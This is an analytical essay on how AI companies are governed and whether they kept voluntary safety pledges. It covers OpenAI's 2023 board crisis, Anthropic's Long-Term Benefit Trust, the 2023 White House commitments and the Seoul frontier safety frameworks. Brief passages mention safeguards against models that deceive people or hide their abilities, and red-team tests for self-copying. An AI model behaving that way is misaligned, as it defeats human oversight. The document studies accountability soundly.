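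In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and the nonprofit's board could dismiss the company's chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep him out. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

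The directors had given employees no detailed account of what Altman had done, so even potential sympathisers had little reason to support them. Employees also had money at stake, because a planned share sale valued the company at about $86 billion. OpenAI's employees defeated a board with nearly all the power that company law can give, whereas the council that Google employees had ended in 2019 had no power.

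The directors also lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the directors had legal control of OpenAI but got less warning of its most important product than Axon's unpaid critics would have expected for a new camera feature.

A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, drew the broader lesson that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under the pressure of profit. The episode supports them to the extent that a board may have nothing left to govern if the company's staff and main investor leave.

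### The power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviews the safety of major models before launch and can delay a release until the company deals with the committee's concerns. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The members are OpenAI directors who don't work for the company, so they are outside management but still part of OpenAI.

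OpenAI had planned to free its business from its nonprofit's control, which would have made it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, have legal powers over charities. In May 2025, after talks with them and with civic leaders, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. This is one of the clearest cases of outsiders changing an AI company's decision when money was at stake, but no company appointed the attorneys general, and OpenAI could not have closed their offices.

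In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, on several conditions. The nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the directors of the business. On questions of safety and security, those directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee would remain part of the nonprofit and have the authority to halt a release even if OpenAI's other rules allowed it. Kolter would not be a director of the business but could attend its board meetings.

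One weakness of the conditions is that most of the people who could overrule the business were already running it. When the conditions took effect, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI agreed to add a second such director within a year. The attorneys general may matter more, since they can take action if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

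It is unclear whether the committee has used its power. In late 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. Press accounts of why OpenAI shelved adult mode mention advisers, employees and investors, but not this committee. Even an unused veto can have an effect if engineers fix a model because they expect the committee to object, but outsiders can't tell whether this is happening or the committee just approves everything.

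### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust influences products less directly, since its main power is to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the original design, under which the Trust would choose one director at first and eventually three of five. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for the share sale, the Trust can generally remove the directors it elects, who will form a majority of the board.

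Popular AI points out that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. But a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the Trust can block important decisions. Both may be right. According to loops, Anthropic has to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The Trust could then ask its chosen directors to vote against the transfer, and replace them if they refused.

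Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so managers can't simply dismiss them. But trustees can take jobs at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might later want an executive job has some reason to stay on good terms with the executives.

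The Trust has also been slow to use the majority it is entitled to. Its choices seem to have filled all four of its seats for only about a month in 2026, from the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in mid-April to another director's resignation in May. The seat was still empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive breaks a tie, loops notes, so Dario Amodei could win a vote that split along those lines until the Trust filled the seat, which it could have done at any time.

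Anthropic's seven founders will remain powerful too, because they jointly hold the special share that carries a narrow majority of general shareholder votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date. The Trust may therefore matter more in ten years than it does now.

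The Trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power has allowed a manager into a role that the Nasdaq stock exchange usually reserves for independent directors. Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She can't use the role to override the Trust's own choices, though.

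Since February 2026, when Anthropic revised its frontier safety framework, the Trust has also had a role in approving some of the company's risk reports. That role brings the Trust closer to decisions about models than choosing directors does. Two of its directors, Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

No public record shows the Trust rejecting a risk report, removing a director or disagreeing with management. Perhaps the founders and trustees want the same things, since Anthropic's founders designed the Trust and the company chose its first members. They may instead settle disputes in private, or the trustees may not know enough about AI to object. Mowshowitz calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In October its four trustees were a global-health executive, a national-security expert, a former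 head of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist.

Selling shares to the public makes a conflict more likely. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its mission as well as profit, but experts told the Associated Press that it has wide leeway in measuring its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when that benefit "becomes costly", according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The trustees could then replace directors who put profit first, but only if they noticed in time and were willing to fight the founders.

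### Review committees inside companies

The best-documented refusals come from committees of employees. In September 2021, Reuters described projects that such committees at Google, Microsoft and IBM had rejected or restricted over the previous two years. The committees were part of the approval process, so they reviewed a project before the company had promised it to anyone.

Google's cloud business wanted to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. Its managers thought such tools could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because a system that learned from past loans might repeat past discrimination. The committee then told the business to turn down all deals about creditworthiness until it had resolved the problem. Google also blocked new features for reading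 people's emotions.

Microsoft's panel considered software that mimics voices, which could restore speech to people who had lost it but could also help someone impersonate another person. The panel allowed the software with restrictions, including a requirement for the speaker's consent. Early in the pandemic, a client asked IBM for face recognition that could spot fevers and missing masks. IBM's board refused because it concluded that people could do the checks with less intrusion on privacy.

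The Google case does well on the four questions for a claimed success. The refusal followed the committee's vote, and the company gave up a possible foothold in a large market. Other causes are harder to rule out, since Google might have feared lawsuits over biased lending. Reuters reported the decisions soon after the companies made them, so it couldn't show how long they lasted. Its account also came largely from the people in charge of AI ethics at the three companies, who had much more reason to mention the refusals than the projects they had failed to stop.

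By contrast, the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed often reviewed products that were about to ship. Both groups were employees, so working inside the company can't explain the difference. A company loses far less when a committee that has to approve its deals rejects one before signing than when a committee rejects a nearly finished product.

### Power, access or support

The cases that led to a visible decision can be compared on all three explanations. Anthropic's Trust is missing because it has had no known dispute. "Support" means help from people the company couldn't easily ignore, such as its staff, regulators or the press.

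| Decision | Formal power | Access before the company committed itself | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board on single posts | Binding | No, it rules after Meta has acted | Little needed | Meta carries out the rulings |
| Meta's moderation changes, January 2025 | Advice only | No formal consultation | Critics outside, but political pressure for the changes | Meta went ahead |
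| Community notes outside the United States | Advice only | Yes | Little | Meta tests first, but has not sent a risk report |
| OpenAI's dismissal of Altman | Full legal control | Poor information about products | Staff and Microsoft opposed the board | Reversed in five days |
| OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control | Powers under state law | Yes | Civic leaders | OpenAI changed the plan |
| Google's lending project | Approval required | Yes | Apparently little needed | Google refused the deal |
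| Axon's Taser drone for schools | Advice only | Very little | Press and public, after members spoke out | Paused, then resumed as research |

Formal power clearly matters when it applies to one specific decision and the company has agreed to obey. It explains the effect of the Oversight Board's rulings and helps explain Google's refusal. It does not explain what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when the most powerful body in the table had the least success. Everyone involved knows that a power is difficult to use if using it would throw the whole company into crisis.

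Early access explains decisions about products better than any other single factor. The Oversight Board's dealings with Meta allow a nearly fair comparison, because the Board had equally little power over Meta's policies in the American changes and the tests abroad. It had no say in the American changes, but Meta asked it first about the tests abroad and followed at least part of its advice. Access can also help people with no formal power. OpenAI has widened its internal monitoring since METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it and published its findings in October 2026.

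Access isn't enough when the chief executive badly wants something. Axon's ethics board studied the police version of the Taser drone for a year, voted against it and was overruled. In conflicts like this, outside support seems to decide the result. Axon paused the project only after a public outcry, OpenAI's directors lost because almost nobody supported them, and the attorneys general succeeded because they had legal authority.

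These are only a handful of cases, and the most important comparison has a selection effect. Companies decide when to consult a body early, and they may do so mainly when they are undecided or don't expect much trouble. Meta asked about expanding community notes, which it could do slowly, but not about ending American fact-checking, which it had already decided to do. Some of the apparent benefit of early access may therefore come from the company's openness to advice on that question. A body that companies had to consult early would be a much better test.

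## Did companies keep the promises they made to the White House in 2023?

AI companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023, but nobody had the job of asking whether they kept them, which even a weak outside board could have done. Researchers who later searched the companies' own publications found evidence that about half of what was promised had been done. The companies may have kept more of their promises without publishing the evidence, and they might have done much of what they promised even without the pledge.

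### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House pledge in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups the pledge's eight promises under safety, security and trust.

On safety, companies promised to have insiders and outsiders try to make their models do dangerous things, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments. On security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who report flaws. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole them could run the model.

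The other four promises concerned trust. Companies would help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what their new models could and couldn't do. They would prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias, and develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The wording left companies a lot of room. In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so they covered no model that the public could use on the day the companies signed. For the second round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead applied these promises to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Without that change, a smaller developer might never have released a model that the promises covered.

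The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, but nobody defined which regulations would count. The White House set no deadlines and, apart from the reports on new models, did not ask companies to publish evidence that they had acted on their promises.

### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the pledge, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose.

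Two researchers judged every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. All four researchers then discussed the other 117 items. Vague wording was a main cause of the disagreements. If two people who have studied the pledge closely often can't agree on whether a company kept it, the public is unlikely to be able to tell.

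| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%). Apple came last with 4, but it had only five months between signing and the cut-off, while every other company had at least 15.

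The scores in the table come from the published paper, whose main text gives an overall average of 53.3%. That matches the individual scores, which total 256 of 480 points. The abstract gives 54%. An early version by Wang and colleagues gave 52%, and the conference's web page for the paper still does. The published text also lists Adobe's score as 37%, but its group averages are consistent only with a score of 50%.

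The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership helped companies earn one of the 30 points, for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, but that point accounts for only about 3 percentage points of the 33-point gap.

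Early signatories scored higher than later ones, but this is nearly the same finding as the Forum members' lead, because six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 were members by the cut-off. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the average for the September group. This suggests that being a large developer of advanced models mattered more than signing early, though one company is not enough to be sure.

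The results for individual promises are more informative than the overall average.

| Promise | Indicators | What Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk listed in the pledge |
| Sharing information | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
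| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% on average, with eight companies at zero |
| Identifying AI-made images and sound | 4 | 92% on average, but half the companies made no models of this kind |
| Reporting on new models | 7 | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
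| Helping with society's problems | 3 | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

The weight-security score of 16.7% is based on only 8 points out of a possible 48 (three indicators for each of 16 companies). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each, and Google and Amazon earned one each. The published text gives 22.9% in one place, but that would require 11 points. The five companies that scored could have earned at most 10 between them, because none earned all three points.

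Every company kept the promise to describe what its models can do, but the pledge probably made little difference there, because companies advertise their models' abilities anyway.

### What a point is worth

A low score doesn't show that a company broke its promises, because Wang and colleagues counted silence as failure and most of the promises did not require companies to disclose anything. This matters most for the security of model weights, since a company may protect its weights well and prefer not to reveal how. Some disclosure is clearly possible, though, since at least one company met each of the three security indicators.

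A company that offers rewards for reporting flaws wants people to know about them, since a secret reward attracts no reports. Silence therefore suggests that a company offers no reward. This makes the 34% average on that promise better evidence of broken promises than the 17% average on weight security, even though it is twice as high.

Some promises also didn't suit the companies that made them, and this affected scores in both directions. Several signatories largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect, but they still scored zero for not describing how they protected them. On the promise about images and sound, by contrast, the eight companies with no such models all got full marks. Without those 32 points, the overall average falls from 53.3% to 50%:

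(256 − 32) ÷ (480 − 32) = 224 ÷ 448 = 50%.

Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a constructive step even if it also did something that worked against that step, so a point doesn't show that the company did something well. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

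The verdict on a promise can depend on how strictly it is read. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, although the pledge was meant to cover them. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for that promise. OpenAI may have widened the scheme later in 2024, or Wang and colleagues may have judged it more leniently. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He thought the wording on rewards was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied.

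The two checks agree better on red-teaming. Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the pledge names. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. Neither company earned Wang and colleagues' point for covering every listed risk. OpenAI did, although Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week. A yes-or-no indicator can record that a company ran tests, but not whether it left enough time to act on the results.

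Wang and colleagues also couldn't separate the pledge's influence from a selection effect, because they had no scores from before the signing or from companies that didn't sign. Their search covered what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before the first signing, so a company could earn a point for something it did before it signed.

The Frontier Model Forum is perhaps the most likely result of the pledge. Companies promised in July 2023 to establish or join a forum on safety standards, and four of them founded this one the same month. But they founded it so quickly that they were probably already planning it, and they may have promised a forum because they were about to start one.

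### How to write a better pledge

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations. First, a promise should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Second, promises should fit each signatory's business or its role in the supply chain. The White House had already tried this in a 2024 pledge against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations because they run different platforms. Third, companies should publish evidence that the public can check, for example in a report six months after signing.

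The researchers hope such reports would help show whether companies did anything they wouldn't have done otherwise. A report written after signing might not be enough, because a company can fill it with projects it had already planned. Reports would be more useful if each company also described its practices on the day it signed, so outsiders could see what changed.

### The elections accord

In February 2024, technology companies made another pledge, and this one did include openness. At the Munich Security Conference, they promised "reasonable precautions" against deepfakes that deliberately trick voters, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). Twenty companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 27. The signers included AI developers and social media platforms such as TikTok and X.

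The AI Elections Accord's *The Commitments* lists eight steps that the companies promised to take through 2024. They would develop tools such as watermarks, assess their own models for risks to elections, look for deceptive content on their platforms and deal with what they found. They would also share methods with one another, consult outside experts, support public education and tell the public how they were handling the problem. The companies promised only to be "seeking to detect" deceptive content, so a company that looked and found none would have kept that promise.

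The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, assessed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It used three sets of company statements: replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, updates on the accord's website that September, and replies to its own request in December. For each promise, it judged whether a company had reported meeting it, had reported meeting part of it, or had reported nothing. It then combined each company's best ratings from the three sets.

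About 85% of companies gave Senator Warner some information, but fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Companies may have taken Warner more seriously because he could hold hearings or write laws, but they may also have responded more because he asked before the elections. On average, companies' reports covered only about two-thirds of the eight promises. Six signatories, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times.

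The answers also varied in quality. Google wrote to Warner about spending €25 million on media literacy. X told him that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but didn't describe what those teams did.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) used a fairer method than Wang and colleagues did in one respect, because companies could receive a "not applicable" rating. Arm, for example, designs computer processors and did not need a policy on deceptive posts. But the Brennan Center also relied on companies' own claims without checking them.

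All of the worst ratings were for promises that a company had not reported on. In 65.5% of these cases the company had sent no report, and in the other 34.5% its report left out the promise. The Brennan Center therefore found no company that had failed to act, only companies that had failed to report. Not reporting was itself a failure, because the companies had promised to be open with the public.

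Google's results show how much the ratings depended on what companies chose to write. Its letter to Warner earned full marks for public education, but its update on the accord's website earned only a partial rating for the same promise because it listed no specific actions. Both documents covered much of the same year, so Google's conduct is unlikely to explain the difference.

Nobody has direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of a major election in 2024. That doesn't show the accord worked, since no one knows how much deceptive content would have spread without it. The Brennan Center wants signatories of any future accord to pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by outside experts. Auditors would then not depend solely on the company they were checking for their fees.

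### After the change of administration

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The companies' promises remained in place after the officials who had asked for them left, but any company that had signed only to please the Biden administration could now quietly drop its pledge.

At least in public, Amazon and Google stood by their promises. Eight days after the 2025 inauguration, Schrantz (2025), writing for Amazon, told the Brennan Center that the company continued to invest in AI safety "in line with those commitments". Google had replied shortly before the inauguration with a list of what it had done on each promise. Some items were substantial, such as extending its watermarking tool to text and video. But Google also listed two newer pledges, the elections accord and the one that companies signed at Seoul in 2024, and a company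 that counts new pledges as progress on old ones can keep reporting progress just by signing more of them.

Anthropic briefly seemed to be an exception. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that the White House commitments had disappeared from the web page where Anthropic tracked its promises. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said the removal was unintentional and that the company still followed the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). By late August Anthropic had listed them again, which supports Clark's account.

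Wang and colleagues praise that same page as an example for other companies because it matches Anthropic's actions to its promises. Outsiders could spot the missing commitments only because Anthropic had published a list. Publishing one can therefore make a company look worse than a rival that says nothing.

These statements were easy to make, and nobody appears to have rescored the 16 companies on their 2023 promises. In July 2026, Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. That finding makes the companies' assurances less convincing, but the review didn't score companies on the White House pledge.

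Companies could also argue that some of the promises have expired, since they were meant to last only until regulation arrived. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and with other legal requirements. The pledge didn't specify whose regulations would count, so it is unclear whether a state law is enough to end a promise made to the White House.

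In September 2026 Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a new pledge, a set of voluntary standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All except xAI had also signed in 2023. The new pledge has four points and focuses on independent audits and stronger internal controls.

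The newer accord also has deadlines, which the 2023 pledge lacked. In early December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates for four central goals, although the accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and the dates for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Anyone will be able to check whether a company has named an auditor on time, but its other promises will be much harder to check unless the auditors can publish what they find.

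## Did companies keep the safety pledge they signed at Seoul in 2024?

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies pledged to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promises the White House collected in 2023 had no deadlines. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published a framework. It is much harder to establish whether those 12 followed their frameworks, but California can now fine large developers that break their own.

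### What the signatories promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the pledge with 16 signatories, including the largest American developers as well as Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from Abu Dhabi and Zhipu from China. Four more companies joined later. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), it added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. MLex (2025) reported that the new names included Chinese companies.

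The pledge, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments. Companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before deploying them. They also promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would become "intolerable", give examples, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. The most demanding commitment was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

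Each company set its own thresholds, though it was supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including its government where appropriate. A company that set its thresholds high enough would never have to stop anything. Companies could change their approach if they published their reasons, and could withhold commercially sensitive details. The pledge named nobody to check on them.

Anyone can look at a company's website to see whether it has published a framework, but checking whether the company follows it usually requires test results and decision records that only the company has.

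### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* keeps track of the documents. The table shows the position in December 2025.

| What the signatory had published | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | 12 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | 2 | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
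| No framework | 6 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight companies did not keep the Seoul pledge. That matches METR's list if IBM's and Samsung's partial documents don't count as keeping the pledge. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework.

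At most 11 of the 20 signatories met the February 2025 deadline with a finished framework. Eight still had no full framework in December, and xAI, which had published a draft, did not release its final version until August. According to METR, at least nine companies met the deadline: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Missing the deadline is a minor failing for any company that joined only three days before the summit, but publishing nothing for the next ten months is harder to excuse.

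Nobody appears to have published a newer count of all 20 signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. At least two signatories were therefore still behind more than two years after the pledge began.

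The pledge can't explain all 12 frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies began publishing such policies voluntarily in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and Anthropic published its first version that month. The pledge more plausibly influenced companies that had no framework in May 2024 and published one as the deadline approached, such as Meta. These companies may have been copying competitors or preparing for European law, but the timing suggests that a public deadline helped.

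### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded all 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the highest standard.

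Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33% and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A fairer benchmark is a framework that combines the best provision any AI company has already adopted on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median.

Companies were weakest on risks they hadn't thought of. None committed to a process for finding new kinds of danger, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

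The frameworks also left companies many ways to avoid acting. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Meta promised security protections only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Seoul pledge contained no such condition. The condition makes some sense, because one careful company can't prevent a disaster caused by another, but if every company waits for the others, none has to act.

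The Midas Project is the watchdog group that noticed Anthropic's missing White House commitments. Within days of the Paris summit, it found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise (The Midas Project, 2025). Its tracker later gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers a C or worse, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

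The table compares two later sets of grades for the seven signatories in the Future of Life Institute's index. A panel of seven experts gave the institute's grades.

| Signatory | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Safety-framework grade from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |
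| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework to score | D− |
| Mistral | No framework to score | F |

The two sets of grades mostly agree on the order of the companies, though not on Meta and Google. Stelling and colleagues graded only the wording of each framework, and they found that Google's left more to the company's discretion than Meta's. Zhipu had no framework, but the institute gave it a D− rather than an F, largely because of the Chinese regulations it has to follow. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's role, but readers may want to discount that score.

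Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest, and say outsiders can't tell which without independent audits.

### Did companies follow their frameworks?

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded how far five signatories had put their frameworks into practice. It reported that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented theirs, based on the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI was still implementing its framework, and Google DeepMind's and Meta's progress was unclear.

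xAI's rating is hard to accept. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues also point out that Grok 4's cyberattack capabilities exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, which xAI released the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. Strictly speaking, xAI may not have broken a final promise, because it had only a draft when it released the model. But removing a limit just after a model has passed it defeats the purpose of setting one in advance.

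Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until about three weeks later, so people used the model in the meantime without that information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outsiders had tested the model. The pledge promised public transparency but set no deadline for reporting on each model, so Google could defend itself on the wording.

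The most detailed dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

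OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. It had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

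OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests that decided whether it applied, and interpreted it when it became inconvenient. The company may be right about what it meant, but it could have clarified the wording before the release, when doing so would have looked less self-serving.

Anthropic's Mythos model is the best evidence of a company keeping the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous. Mythos was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that in April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of vetted organisations. CSIS calls this consistent with the Seoul pledge but notes that nobody could have forced Anthropic to do it. Anthropic had weakened its own pause commitment two months earlier, so a written promise probably wasn't its main reason for limiting the release. It may have thought a general release too dangerous, or feared being blamed if criminals used the model.

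### From pledge to law

In September 2024, four months after Seoul, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Newsom then commissioned a report from AI experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which companies design their own safety practices and the government has ways to check them. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used the report to expand a narrower bill, SB 53. He announced the change in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and Newsom signed the bill that September.

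SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework much like the one in the Seoul pledge. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, and a later Illinois law take a similar approach. In Europe, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. METR (2025) notes that the code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, a higher standard than the Seoul pledge set.

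CSIS describes the relationship between the pledge and these laws as "coevolution", in which many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on the pledge, the European code and the American bills at roughly the same time. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the European code. The pledge did not simply cause the laws, but legislators could more easily require a safety framework once a dozen companies had shown that they could write one.

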